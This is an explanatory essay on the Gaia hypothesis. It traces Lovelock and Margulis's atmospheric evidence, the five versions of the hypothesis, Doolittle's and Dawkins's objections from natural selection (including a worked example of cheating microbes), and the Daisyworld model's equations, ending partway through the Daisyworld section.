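# The Gaia hypothesis: can a planet regulate itself without anything aiming at it?

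## What Lovelock and Margulis claimed, and why

The Gaia hypothesis is the claim that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth's environment within the range life needs. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, published the idea in 1972 and named it after the Greek goddess of the Earth, at the suggestion of the novelist William Golding. He developed it over the rest of the decade with Lynn Margulis, an American biologist who studied the evolution of microbes. By "environment" they meant such things as the planet's temperature, the acidity of its oceans and the mix of gases in its air. All organisms live with these conditions and collectively change them.

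By Lovelock's account, most geochemists ignored the idea at first. The few evolutionary biologists who took it up objected that natural selection could not produce planetary regulation. Much of what Lovelock and Margulis wrote about life's influence on the planet is now ordinary science. Whether life *regulates* the planet is a separate question, and the word needs careful definition.

### Feedback, regulation and homeostasis

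An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals shrink at different rates as they cool, so the strip bends. When the room falls below, say, 20 °C, the strip touches a contact and switches the heater on. As the room warms, the strip straightens and breaks the contact, which switches the heater off. This keeps the room near 20 °C even as heat leaks out through the windows.

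Engineers call the cold outside a forcing, an external influence that pushes a variable, here the room's temperature. The heater supplies negative feedback, in which a change sets off effects that reduce it. In positive feedback, a change sets off effects that enlarge it. For instance, snow has a high albedo, meaning that it reflects a large fraction of incoming light, so a planet that cools a little gains snow, reflects more sunlight, and cools further. "Negative" and "positive" refer to the sign of a number, not to whether the feedback is good or bad.

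If a forcing alone would shift the temperature by D degrees, and feedback adds g degrees for every degree of the final shift T, then T = D + gT, so T = D / (1 − g). For a forcing of 2 degrees, the final shift is 1 degree if g = −1 and 4 degrees if g = 0.5. As g approaches 1, the shift grows without limit until something outside the formula stops it, such as the planet running out of surface to freeze.

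A system regulates a variable when its own response opposes departures from some value or range. A steady reading doesn't prove regulation. The air deep in a cave stays at nearly the same temperature all year because the rock insulates it, without any response from the cave. To test for regulation, you have to disturb the variable and see whether the system counteracts the change. Lovelock and Margulis proposed this kind of test in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (1974), their fullest early statement of the hypothesis. Their example was the human body, whose core temperature holds steady while the air around it ranges from 0 to 45 °C.

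The body keeps its temperature steady partly by sweating. On a hot day the blood warms by a fraction of a degree, nerve cells in the brain respond, and the sweat glands release water, which carries heat away from the skin as it evaporates. As the body cools, the sweating eases off. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for processes of this kind, which keep a variable within the range an organism needs. The Gaia hypothesis extends the term to regulation that keeps a variable within the range life as a whole needs.

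Lovelock (1983), in *Gaia as seen through the atmosphere*, also distinguished passive from active feedback. On a watery planet, warming may produce more cloud, which may shade the surface and slow the warming. This passive feedback keeps the temperature somewhat constant, but at a level that depends on the properties of water and may not suit life. An active system, like a thermostat, can hold any value that someone or something has set. Lovelock put the Earth in the active class, which raises the question of where a planet would get its setting.

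A person chooses a thermostat's setting, but the body's setting comes from natural selection, which is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits. All of these conditions are necessary. If the members are all alike, selection has nothing to act on. If offspring do not resemble their parents, each generation loses the effects of selection on the last. If the traits make no difference to survival or reproduction, only chance decides who leaves descendants. When all the conditions hold, traits can accumulate because of what they do. Biologists call such a trait an adaptation. The effect that selection favoured is the trait's function. The function of sweating is cooling, while the salt that sweat leaves on the skin is a by-product, an effect that was not selected for. Nobody chooses a setting for the Earth,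 and the Earth has no obvious parents, offspring or rivals.

### From Mars to Gaia

According to Clarke and Dutreuil (2022), in the *Introduction* to their edition of the letters between Lovelock and Margulis, Lovelock trained as an analytical chemist, spent twenty years at a medical research institute in London, and in 1957 invented the electron capture detector, which can measure minute traces of chemical compounds. He left the institute in 1961 to work for himself. That same year, NASA invited him to its Jet Propulsion Laboratory to help with gas chromatographs (devices that separate a mixture into its component gases) for craft that would land on other planets.

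In the mid-1960s, NASA wanted to know whether Mars had life, and Lovelock and his colleague Dian Hitchcock argued that it could find out without landing there. On a lifeless planet, the gases in the air react with one another and with the rocks until they come close to chemical equilibrium, where no further net reaction occurs. Sunlight disturbs this a little by splitting molecules in the upper air. Organisms disturb it much more, because they take raw materials from the air and release wastes into it. The air of a living planet should therefore contain gases that would otherwise have reacted with one another and disappeared, and an astronomer could look for them from a distance.

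The air of Mars is nearly all carbon dioxide and close to chemical equilibrium, so Lovelock and Hitchcock concluded that the planet was barren. By the same reasoning, the Earth almost certainly had life. Lovelock also noticed that the Earth's air, though a reactive mixture, has stayed much the same for far longer than the individual gases last in it, and he took that steadiness as a sign of control.

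Lovelock also came to the idea by a second route, according to Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour in *Life on Earth is hard to spot*. He took his detector across the oceans and found chemicals made by living things, including dimethyl sulphide. If organisms make part of their surroundings, it is not obvious where the organisms end. He began to think of the air as something like a mink's fur or a snail's shell, a nonliving thing that an animal produces and depends on.

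Margulis approached the same question from biology. By 1970 she had argued in print, after what Clarke and Dutreuil count as fifteen rejections, that cells with nuclei arose from mergers of simpler microbes. She was now wondering what microbes contributed to the atmosphere, and she asked the astronomer Carl Sagan, her former husband, whom to consult about the composition of the air. He suggested Lovelock. She and Lovelock had attended a NASA-funded conference on the origins of life in 1968 but, as Lovelock remembered it, had not discussed anything. She wrote to him in the summer of 1970, and their joint work on Gaia began in 1972.

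### An atmosphere far from equilibrium

In their 1974 paper Lovelock and Margulis compared the air of the Earth with that of its neighbours and with the air the Earth would have if somebody took all life away. Their estimates, in millibars of pressure, were these:

| Gas | Venus | Mars | Earth today | Earth without life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 90,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Nitrogen | 1,000 | 0.05 | 780 | 1 |
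| Oxygen | 0 | 0.1 | 210 | 1 |

They worked out the last column by following the chemistry forward. Lightning, ultraviolet light and combustion make nitrogen react with oxygen, and the products end up as nitrate, which dissolves in the sea and stays there. This removes most of the oxygen along with the nitrogen. Sunlight keeps splitting water and carbon dioxide, which releases a little more oxygen, enough to remove the rest of the nitrogen. Apart from argon, the air that remains is mostly carbon dioxide, like that of Mars and Venus.

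Lovelock and Margulis's most striking evidence was that the air contains both oxygen and methane. The two gases react in sunlight, and by the 1974 estimate a molecule of methane lasted about seven years. At chemical equilibrium the air would contain essentially no methane. The actual concentration, 1.5 parts per million, was about 10²⁹ times the equilibrium value. Something must therefore replace the methane continually. Most of it comes from bacteria living where oxygen does not reach, while plants, algae and other microbes replace the oxygen.

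Lovelock and Margulis wanted a general measure of this oddity and took one from physics, based on entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. A living thing keeps its own entropy low by taking in high-quality energy and releasing it in degraded form. Flames and whirlpools do this too, but on a smaller scale and only briefly. Lovelock and Margulis defined the information in a system as I = S₀ − S, where S₀ is the entropy its components would have at equilibrium and S is the system's actual entropy. The larger I is, the more clearly the system stands out from a lifeless background. The atmosphere stands out so clearly by this measure that they counted it as part of the biosphere, their word for all living organisms together, and drew the outer boundary of the living system at the edge of space.

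All this is strong evidence that life shapes the air, but it does not establish that the air is regulated. If reactions destroy methane in proportion to how much of it there is, a steady supply produces a steady concentration without any controller, much as a bath with the tap running and the plug out settles at some level. That leaves unexplained why the supply stayed within bounds for millions of years while species came and went. Lovelock and Margulis asked how such a system could be stable in the long run without homeostasis. They thought homeostasis was the only good explanation, but others have proposed different ones, including luck.

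Lovelock and Margulis also asked what purpose each gas served. They estimated that producing methane takes up to 5 per cent of the energy that photosynthesis captures, and reasoned that the methane must serve some purpose because biology is seldom wasteful. They suggested that it carries hydrogen into the upper air, where the hydrogen can escape to space and so leave the planet with more oxygen. They thought that ammonia neutralised the acids an oxygen-rich world produces, and that nitrous oxide perhaps had to do with the ozone layer. They admitted that such questions would be circular outside the Gaia hypothesis, but wrote that within it, asking the function of methane was no stranger than asking the function of a clotting protein in blood.

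A biologist would object that the clotting protein has a function because selection favoured animals whose blood clotted, but the energy certain microbes use to make methane doesn't show that its effect on the upper atmosphere is any part of why they make it. The methane could be a by-product, like the salt on the skin.

### A faint young sun and a mild Earth

Stars brighten as they age. The sun was some 25 to 30 per cent fainter when the Earth was young, by the usual estimates, and Lovelock in 1983 gave 25 per cent as the consensus among astronomers. The figures available in 1974 were looser. He and Margulis wrote then that the sun's output had risen by between 30 and 100 per cent since life began, with 70 per cent as the most recent estimate. (A rise of 70 per cent would make the early sun about 41 per cent fainter than today's.)

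A dimmer sun should have meant a colder Earth. The earliest air was rich in hydrogen compounds such as ammonia, which trap heat and may have made up for the weaker sunlight. But hydrogen escapes to space, and according to the 1974 estimate, ammonia was no longer chemically stable by about 3.2 billion years ago. If ordinary chemistry had then taken its course, the air would have become nitrogen with about as much carbon dioxide as now. Lovelock and Margulis calculated that such an atmosphere would have given a temperature between −5 and −16 °C, depending on how faint the sun was. Ice and snow, which reflect sunlight, could have lowered it further.

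Geologists, however, find signs of liquid water throughout the rock record. Lovelock and Margulis inferred that the oceans had never frozen in the past 3.5 billion years and that the mean temperature had never risen above 50 °C. They set aside the ice ages, arguing that glaciers seldom reach the latitudes between 45° north and 45° south, where 70 per cent of the Earth's surface lies.

Some of this has not held up. Part of their evidence for mild temperatures was that life had survived, but microbes survive across a wide range of temperatures. Their calculation of a cold early Earth assumed that ancient air held about as much carbon dioxide as modern air. Within a decade, other researchers had proposed that it held several hundred times more, and that the weathering of rock had drawn it down as the sun brightened. Geologists have also since found evidence of "snowball Earth" episodes, far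 more severe than the ice ages the 1974 paper considered. It is still a puzzle that the planet never became permanently uninhabitable despite a large, one-sided forcing over billions of years.

### What they concluded

The 1974 paper considers two explanations for why physical and chemical changes on Earth followed a path favourable to life. This might have happened "always by blind chance", or life might have gained control of the planetary environment early on and kept it. Lovelock and Margulis chose the second explanation. They hypothesised that the biosphere works as an "active adaptive control system" and can hold the Earth in homeostasis. They used the name Gaia for the biosphere together with all the parts of the Earth with which it actively interacts. The name thus covered both a supposed entity and a hypothesis about what that entity does.

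Sagan and a colleague, George Mullen, had already suggested that early organisms gave off enough ammonia to keep the planet warm. Lovelock and Margulis thought that this could well be part of the answer, but that no unguided process would be reliable enough. If the supply of ammonia failed, or a microbe evolved that consumed it, the Earth would freeze permanently. They therefore argued that there had to be a system "able to sense the trend and actively control the means" of opposing it. Oxygen was another example of something they thought needed regulating. Its arrival in the air, which they dated to between one and two billion years ago, poisoned a vast range of species. They argued that too much oxygen would be dangerous today in a different way, because above about 25 per cent even rain forests might burn.

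This requirement of sensing and control is the boldest claim in the paper, but Lovelock and Margulis gave no mechanism for it. They said that working one out was not their purpose, though changes in atmospheric gases, surface reflectivity or the evaporation of water were all conceivable means. Their closing pages are much more modest than their abstract. They offered the hypothesis "at least for entertainment" and to prompt new questions, and they doubted that proof would ever approach certainty. They were less guarded in a companion paper of the same year, *Homeostatic Tendencies of the Earth's Atmosphere*. There they held that chance alone was unlikely to account for conditions that had stayed optimal for surface life, and that organisms expend energy to maintain them.

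Lovelock brought the idea to general readers in a 1979 book. Lenton and colleagues point out that he wrote it in the language of cybernetics, the study of control systems, and used none of the terms evolutionary biologists use to discuss cooperation, such as fitness, costs and cheaters. They think biologists should have seen from this that Lovelock and Margulis were not trying to explain worldwide altruism. They may be right, but readers who had seen "by and for the biosphere" in a paper's title and "a set of purposes" in its text had some reason to think otherwise.

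### Five versions of the hypothesis

James Kirchner, an Earth scientist and Gaia's most persistent critic from the geological side, complained that people were arguing about several hypotheses under one name. In *The Gaia hypothesis* (1989), he sorted them from the self-evident to the highly speculative. Wilkinson (2014), in a review of Toby Tyrrell's book *On Gaia*, lists five versions, taken from a chapter Kirchner published in 1991.

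| Version | What it asserts | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Influential | Living things affect the non-living environment | Undisputed |
| Coevolutionary | Living things and the environment each change the other over time | Undisputed, though some would not call it Gaia |
| Homeostatic | Life's effects on the environment make it more stable | In dispute |
| Teleological | Life regulates the environment for life's own sake | Withdrawn by Lovelock |
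| Optimizing | Life makes the environment as favourable to itself as possible | Survives in qualified forms |

Nobody now disputes the influential and coevolutionary versions. Without life the air would hold little oxygen, and once it held a lot, different organisms flourished. Kirchner complained that these versions were too obviously true to count as hypotheses, and that scientists had known of life's effects on the planet since the nineteenth century. Wilkinson thinks this gives Lovelock too little credit. Tyrrell, an oceanographer who argues against Gaia, concedes that when Lovelock began, many scientists would have said that physics and chemistry alone had shaped the planet, and that hardly any would now. Tyrrell treats coevolution as a rival theory and Wilkinson counts it as part of Gaia, which is a difference over what the name covers.

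The optimizing version of the hypothesis is unclear in a way that no measurement can resolve. Kirchner asked what could possibly be optimal for the whole biosphere. Oxygen illustrates the problem, because animals need it but it drove whole groups of microbes into airless mud, where their descendants still live. The optimum depends on which species are counted. Lovelock gradually moved away from the language of optimality. In 1982 he and Andrew Watson were still writing of conditions "at an optimum". Lovelock (1989) instead described a state tolerable for the biota, meaning living things collectively, and conceded that the early papers had sometimes been poetic rather than scientific.

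In the teleological version (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal), life regulates the planet in order to benefit from the result. This is the natural reading of "by and for the biosphere", but Lovelock eventually gave it up in print. Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, quotes him in 1995 on the original idea that organisms hold the Earth's conditions constant for their own comfort: "the Gaia hypothesis so stated is wrong." Lovelock proposed instead that self-regulation emerges automatically from the whole system of living things and the material Earth, and that conditions stay constant only for a while and shift as the organisms evolve.

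That leaves the homeostatic version, which most of the serious argument since has been about. Brent Bauman, in *The Feasibility of a Testable Gaia Hypothesis*, quotes Kirchner's wording of its weak and strong forms. In the weak form, the dominant interactions between the living and non-living worlds are stabilising. In the strong form, they make the environment "significantly more stable than it would have been without life". The strong form contains a comparison with an Earth that never existed, so nobody can settle it by showing that the climate was steady. The climate might have been steady because of living things, for unrelated reasons, or in spite of them.

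Kirchner says that he and Gaia's supporters largely agree on how the Earth works. He accepts that living things pervade the chemistry of the Earth's surface, that this must create feedbacks, and that systems of coupled feedbacks can regulate themselves. But he disputes their generalisation that feedbacks through living things *tend* to stabilise, because the same coupling that can damp a change can also amplify it. He thinks they have collected examples of damping and passed over examples of amplification.

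Defenders of homeostatic Gaia therefore need both evidence that the stabilising feedbacks prevailed and an explanation of why they should have, given that no organism can foresee the climate or plan for it. The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle and the zoologist Richard Dawkins had criticised the hypothesis for lacking this explanation. By 1983 Lovelock had accepted that he needed to give one, and he replied with an imaginary planet of black and white daisies.

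## The objection that natural selection cannot produce a self-regulating planet

In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Ford Doolittle (2022) recalled that Lovelock's 1979 book "both delighted and infuriated" him, because he found it charming about life on Earth but deeply wrong about evolution. He had become a close friend of Margulis during a sabbatical in Boston, and she had prepared him for the book. He wrote a short review for the *New York Review of Books*, which turned it down. Margulis disagreed with the review but helped him publish it elsewhere. *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1981) ran it that spring as "Is Nature Really Motherly?", followed by replies from Lovelock and Margulis.

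Doolittle accepted that life had profoundly changed the Earth. He took Lovelock to mean that natural selection had made Gaia, much as it has made bees that keep their hive at a steady temperature, and he did not accuse Lovelock of giving the planet foresight. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) quotes Doolittle's inference that, if Lovelock was right, organisms that help to maintain Gaia must be more likely to leave offspring than organisms that do not. Doolittle could see no reason why they would be.

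Natural selection can favor hives that regulate their temperature because there are many hives and some hold their temperature better than others. A thriving hive sends out a swarm, which founds a new hive whose bees inherit the habits of the old one. A worker who shirks gains very little, because workers seldom breed and their genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen. The Earth differs from a hive in each of these respects. Richard Dawkins made this objection a year after Doolittle in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), a book about the effects that genes have beyond the bodies that carry them.

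### One Earth

Lovelock had written of the purposes and functions of gases, which Dawkins took as a claim that plants make oxygen because it benefits life as a whole. To a Darwinian, that is a claim about what selection has favoured. Bodies regulate themselves well because individuals with better regulation passed on more of their genes. For a planet to have evolved regulation in the same way, Dawkins wrote, it would have needed rival Gaias on other planets. The universe would then be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few well-regulated ones among them.

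We know of only one living planet. Nobody has shown that Mars or Venus, which Lovelock contrasted with Earth to build his case, ever had a biosphere, let alone one that died for lack of regulation. And if some distant biosphere did fail, that would not have affected which organisms live on Earth.

### No offspring

Dawkins thought that even a universe of failed planets would not be enough for natural selection to produce a self-regulating one. Successful planets would also have to spawn copies of their life on new planets.

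This is because sorting can remove the bad cases but cannot build better ones. Suppose that good regulation depends on five separate traits, and that each biosphere has one chance in ten of acquiring each trait. By luck alone, one biosphere in 100,000 will have all five. Killing off the others does not raise the number that have all five. Now let biospheres reproduce, and suppose that each trait helps a little by itself. Biospheres with two of the traits leave more descendants than biospheres with none, the descendants inherit both traits, and some of them acquire another. After enough rounds, all five traits are common. Sweat glands and eyes came about by this kind of accumulation, which depends on inheritance. Boyle reports the same worry about any selection that works without copying: it may only be able to choose among the variants that existed at the start, and the stock of variants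 can only shrink. (Doolittle has since proposed that lasting a long time might count in place of reproducing. In a later paper with the same main title as his recollections, Doolittle still holds that Gaia fails the conditions for selection as biologists usually state them.)

Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, a recent defence of the hypothesis, reply that Dawkins showed only that the Earth is not a "Darwinian individual", a member of a population on which selection can act. His demands for rival planets, reproduction and competition correspond to the standard conditions for selection. In their view the Earth might still be an organism, meaning a system whose parts work together to maintain the whole. Their example is a person together with the microbes in her gut, a partnership that biologists call a holobiont. The partnership digests food well even though it does not reproduce as a unit, since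 she picks up many of the microbes from her surroundings rather than from her parents.

Meynell and Lopez may be right about the word "organism", but the comparison with a holobiont doesn't help much to explain where a planet's regulation would come from. The human partner in the holobiont belongs to a population of reproducing individuals, and selection has had a long time to fit human bodies to their microbes, but no partner in Gaia is in that position.

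### Cheats

Dawkins foresaw that Lovelock might argue that ordinary selection within a single planet, without competition between planets, had produced the regulation. He doubted that anyone could make a model of this work, because it would face the difficulties of group selection, the idea that traits evolve because they are good for a group. The main difficulty is the cheat, an organism that enjoys a shared benefit without using its own resources to produce it.

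Suppose a microbe releases a gas that keeps the climate mild. Making the gas slows the microbe's growth by 1 per cent. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so it helps every microbe equally. Then a mutant appears that makes no gas.

Let G be the growth factor that the climate allows in a given generation. Cheats multiply by G and producers by 0.99G, so the ratio of cheats to producers rises each generation by a factor of G / 0.99G = 1/0.99, or about 1.0101. Because G cancels out, the ratio rises at the same rate whether the gas improves everyone's growth slightly or a hundredfold.

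If cheats start as 1 per cent of the population, there is one cheat for every 99 producers, and the ratio has to grow 99-fold before the two are level. The number of generations this takes is

n = ln 99 / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 4.595 / 0.01005 ≈ 457.

So cheats outnumber producers after about 460 generations. For a microbe that divides once a day, that is fifteen months.

Suppose that microbes grow at a rate of 1 without the gas. The gas adds 50 per cent to every microbe's growth when all of them make it, and proportionally less as producers become rarer.

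| Generation | Producers' share | Growth of a producer | Growth of a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.480 | 1.495 |
| 457 | 50% | 1.238 | 1.250 |
| 914 | 1% | 0.995 | 1.005 |

By the end, every microbe, including the cheats, is growing about a third more slowly than at the start. Yet in every generation the cheats did better than the producers around them, and selection responds only to that relative success.

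The example assumes that the cost is a fixed fraction of growth. If the cost is instead a fixed amount, a large shared benefit makes it relatively smaller and slows the cheats down. A gas that doubled everyone's growth would roughly double the time the cheats need but would not stop them.

Doolittle called Gaia a symbiosis of global dimensions and argued that its members will behave responsibly only if selection acts against irresponsible behaviour. He emphasised that the damage from such behaviour would take thousands or millions of years to arrive, and that mutants with a temporary advantage would have replaced the responsible members of the species long before then. Cheats can indeed spread much faster than that. Even if the population starts with one cheat for every billion producers, the two are equal in number after about 2,060 generations, which is under six years at one division a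 day. The damage would also fall on producers and cheats alike, so it would not favour the producers even when it came.

Boyle discussed a similar case in a 2024 review of a paper that claimed to have found genes for planetary homeostasis. The case involves a hypothetical plant gene for releasing a chemical that helps clouds to form. A mutant that switches the gene off saves the resources needed to make the chemical, while its neighbours go on helping clouds to form. Boyle asks why the mutant should not displace the original.

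Since the 1980s, biologists have become more accepting of group selection, which usually relies on competition among many groups to keep cheats in check. Cheats gain on producers inside each group, but groups with many producers outgrow groups with few. Which effect is stronger depends on how the population is divided and how closely its members are related. Group selection can favour producers among microbes in a patch of mud if the benefit stays in the patch. When the benefit is a gas that spreads round the world, the whole planet is one group, and it has no rival planets to compete with.

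Dawkins mocked the belief in a harmonious balance of nature as the "BBC Theorem", after wildlife programmes that show every creature working for the good of all, with dung beetles as the world's sanitary workers. Meynell and Lopez object that creatures like beetles hardly matter to Gaia, which depends mostly on microbes and chemistry. They are right, but microbes can cheat too. Meynell and Lopez themselves find Dawkins's worry about group selection more compelling than his mockery of wildlife programmes.

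### What the critics granted

Neither critic denied that living things might happen to stabilise the planet. Doolittle said he did not doubt that some of Lovelock's feedback loops existed. According to the *Planetary cybernetics timeline*, an online chronology of the subject, he doubted that natural selection had created them, or that they were "anything but accidental". He compared the idea that organisms manage their environment to keep it habitable with the idea that they adjust the physical constants of the universe so that life can arise.

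Dawkins had a simpler account of why the air suits the creatures that breathe it. Plants release oxygen as a by-product, and animals have evolved to breathe it partly because it is so abundant. On this view, animals adapted to the air, so nothing needed to adjust the air to suit them.

This is a good answer to anyone impressed by how well the present atmosphere suits its inhabitants, but a weaker answer to the evidence Lovelock and Margulis had gathered about temperature. Species can adapt to a slow drift in conditions, but no species can adapt to a planet whose water has all frozen or boiled away. The critics still had to explain why the Earth had never reached either extreme, and the only explanation Doolittle gave in his remark was that this was accidental.

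Other biologists criticised the hypothesis over the following years, many of them troubled by the same talk of purposes. They included the microbiologist John Postgate, in 1988, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Meynell and Lopez think one might have expected to be sympathetic. George Williams, an evolutionary biologist who had done much to discredit group selection, wrote of a "God-is good" syndrome. According to Edge's *Lynn Margulis 1938-2011 "Gaia Is A Tough Bitch"*, critics held that Margulis's fondness for metaphors of symbiosis showed she had succumbed to it, but this charge concerns her temperament and adds nothing to the case that Doolittle and Dawkins had already made.

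### The replies of 1981

Lovelock's reply was brusque, and he told Margulis that he had written it in a hurry. He appealed to emergence, the idea that a whole system can have properties that none of its parts has alone. Margulis argued that evolution has more sources of variation than the critics allowed for, and that symbiosis blurs the boundaries of the units that selection acts on.

Margulis had a point, since her own work had shown that separate microbes can merge into a single cell, and selection then acts on the merged cell. But the merger lasts because the partners reproduce together. The bacterium inside the cell leaves descendants only if its host does, so it can't benefit for long from harming the host. Microbes on opposite sides of an ocean share the air and little else, so one can flourish while the other dies.

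Lovelock's appeal to emergence named the phenomenon without explaining it. Boyle also asks why, if homeostasis simply emerges in complicated systems, it has not emerged from the lifeless chemistry of Mars and Venus. In his judgement, neither reply addressed Doolittle's question, which was whether organisms that help to maintain Gaia leave more descendants than organisms that don't.

NZ Skeptics (1991) reported that Margulis, a decade later, still held that Gaia can actively regulate conditions and attributed the criticism to ignorance of chemical ecology. Lovelock was more unsettled than his first reply suggested. In *1981*, an account of that year's letters, Clarke and Dutreuil (2022) describe a meeting in Hamburg at which the geochemist Dick Holland called Gaia "Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire who believes that everything is for the best. Doolittle had used the same jibe.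 Lovelock, "maddened again", wrote to Margulis proposing a definitive paper that would get rid of the Mother Earth notions, for which he admitted some guilt, and examine what happens when species evolve by natural selection in an environment that their own evolution is changing.

### By-products that cost nothing

The cheat argument assumes that contributing uses resources a cheat could save, but much of what living things do to the air uses no extra resources. Plants split water because they need the hydrogen, and they discard the oxygen. Methane-making microbes get their energy from the reaction that produces methane, which they discard as waste. If cheats save nothing in the worked example, the ratio stays at one cheat to 99 producers. A real cheat would usually do worse, because a plant that stopped releasing oxygen would have stopped photosynthesising, and a microbe that stopped making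 methane would starve.

Microbes make methane as a by-product of getting the energy they need to grow, not as a service to other life. The 1974 paper is therefore mistaken in arguing that methane takes too much energy to produce to be purposeless. Boyle notes that selection need not act for or against the by-products of growth at all.

Because Earth has no rival planets and no offspring, natural selection cannot have given a gas the function of regulating the climate, whether or not making the gas uses up an organism's resources. But something can regulate the climate without having been selected to, as clouds may do on a planet with no life. Someone who claims only that the combined wastes of living things happen to regulate the climate can therefore accept everything Dawkins said about dead planets.

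It is still unclear why these wastes should stabilize the climate rather than disrupt it. If selection does not act on a by-product's effect on the climate, it does nothing to correct a by-product that pushes the climate the wrong way. A microbe with a better way of feeding itself will spread even if its waste ruins the planet for most other species, and this requires no cheating. Lovelock and Margulis themselves describe something like this happening when oxygen first built up. Boyle can find no clear reason why the by-products of life should, on average, make a planet more habitable than the products of lifeless chemistry do. Until someone supplies such a reason, any regulation that results from these by-products is, in Doolittle's word, "accidental".

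Lovelock (2003) recalled coming to agree with Doolittle and Dawkins that the organism, not the biosphere, is the unit of selection. He still thought that "something keeps the Earth habitable". To make that idea respectable, he needed a trait that spread only because it benefited its owner, but whose side effect cooled a warm planet or warmed a cold one. In 1981 he tried plant colour as that trait.

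## Daisyworld: how competing daisies hold a planet's temperature steady

Lovelock recalled that late in 1981 he thought of reducing the environment to one variable, temperature, and all of life to daisies, because the real feedbacks between life and the Earth seemed too numerous and intricate to model. His first published version, from 1983, had grey cattle grazing on black and white flowers. The same year, he and Andrew Watson, of the Marine Biological Association in Plymouth, left out the cattle and wrote the equations that most later work uses. They called the model a parable in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983).

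Daisyworld is an imaginary grey planet circling a star that, like the sun, brightens with age. The planet has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect. Water and nutrients are plentiful everywhere, so only temperature affects how well plants grow. The only plants are two kinds of daisy, identical except that one is darker than the bare ground and the other is lighter.

### The equations

A planet's temperature settles where the energy it radiates to space equals the energy it absorbs from its star. Hotter surfaces radiate more, in proportion to the fourth power of their absolute temperature. So for a planet at T °C,

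σ(T + 273)⁴ = S × L × (1 − A)

Here σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. S is a fixed flux of sunlight, L is the star's luminosity (its brightness relative to a reference value of 1), and A is the planet's albedo. Watson and Lovelock set S at 917 watts per square metre, far more than the Earth receives. In *Daisyworld*, a review of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain that the Earth stays warm with less because it reflects less light and has a greenhouse effect. With the Earth's sunlight, bare Daisyworld would be at about −39 °C.

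Bare ground has an albedo of 0.5, so at L = 1 a planet with no daisies absorbs half of the 917 watts per square metre it receives, and the equation gives a temperature of 26.9 °C.

Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25 and white daisies 0.75. Let B and W be the fractions of the surface they cover, and x the fraction that is bare. The planet's albedo is the average over the three kinds of surface:

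A = 0.25B + 0.75W + 0.5x = 0.5 + 0.25(W − B)

The second form follows because B, W and x add up to 1. If black and white daisies cover equal areas, their effects cancel and the planet reflects as much light as bare ground does.

The daisies do not all experience the planet's average temperature. A black patch absorbs more light than its surroundings and is warmer, although some of the heat flows away to cooler places. In their linear form, Watson and Lovelock's formulas for the local temperatures are

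Tb = T + 20(A − 0.25) for black daisies, and

Tw = T + 20(A − 0.75) for white ones.

On a planet with an albedo of 0.5, black daisies are therefore 5 degrees warmer than the average and white daisies 5 degrees cooler. The factor of 20 represents how well the planet insulates its warm patches from its cool ones. If it were zero, heat would spread perfectly and both colours would have the same temperature. Above a certain value, heat would have to flow from cold places to hot ones, which is physically absurd. Watson and Lovelock chose a value well below that limit. (Their fuller version of these formulas uses fourth powers, and they put the error from the linear version at normally less than 2 degrees.)

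Growth depends on local temperature. At a local temperature of t °C, daisies grow at the rate

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − t)²

This is a parabola that peaks at 1 when t is 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Both colours have the same curve. A seed also needs bare ground to grow on, so the rate at which daisies spread is β multiplied by x. Daisies of both colours die at a rate of 0.3, which gives

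change in B per unit of time = B(xβb − 0.3)

change in W per unit of time = W(xβw − 0.3)

where βb and βw are the growth rates at the black and white daisies' own temperatures. The equations contain no target for the planet's temperature, and no term for what will happen later.

### Why the daisies' temperatures do not depend on the sun

If both colours survive and their areas have stopped changing, xβb and xβw must both equal 0.3. The bare ground x is the same for both, so their growth rates must be equal.

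But black and white daisies can't be at the same temperature. Subtracting one local-temperature formula from the other gives

Tb − Tw = 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees

Two different temperatures give the same growth rate only if they lie equally far from the peak, on opposite sides. So the black daisies must be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. This argument doesn't depend on the star's luminosity, so both temperatures stay the same as the star brightens or dims, as long as both colours survive.

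At 5 degrees from the optimum, the growth rate is β = 1 − 0.003265 × 25 = 0.918, so the fraction of bare ground is x = 0.3 / 0.918 = 0.327. Daisies therefore cover 67.3 per cent of the planet however bright the sun is, and only the split between black and white can change. Wood and colleagues give the same growth rate and total cover from an exact solution that Saunders published in 1994.

If the star suddenly becomes 10 per cent brighter when the planet has settled at 21.8 °C with L = 1, the planet warms to 29.0 °C before the daisies respond. Black daisies are now at 34.6 °C, where they grow at a rate of 0.52. White daisies are at 24.6 °C, close to their optimum, and grow at 0.99. Multiplying these rates by the fraction of bare ground and subtracting the death rate shows that the black area shrinks at about 13 per cent per unit of time while the white area grows at about 2 per cent. The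 planet reflects more light and cools. The black area keeps shrinking until the two growth rates are equal again, with black daisies covering 18 per cent of the planet and white ones 50 per cent. The planet is then at 20.9 °C, whereas a bare planet under the same star would be at 34.1 °C.

Daisyworld passes the test of regulation that Lovelock and Margulis proposed in 1974, although nothing in it measures the planet's temperature. Lovelock (1983) described it in control engineering terms, with growth as the amplifier and natural selection as the sensor. He later wrote that the Daisyworld thermostat has no set point.

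The temperatures of 17.5 °C and 27.5 °C follow from the growth curve and the factor of 20. If Watson and Lovelock had given the daisies an optimum temperature of 30 °C, the same argument would have put the two colours at 25 °C and 35 °C. Whether a planet that settles near its daisies' optimum has a goal is a question for later.

### Three suns

The result about local temperatures makes it easy to work out the temperature of the whole planet. Putting Tb = 27.5 into the formula for black daisies gives

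T = 32.5 − 20A

This equation and the energy balance together have only two unknowns, T and A, so a calculator can find the pair that satisfies both. The albedo then gives the difference between the white and black areas, W − B = 4(A − 0.5), and their sum is always 0.673.

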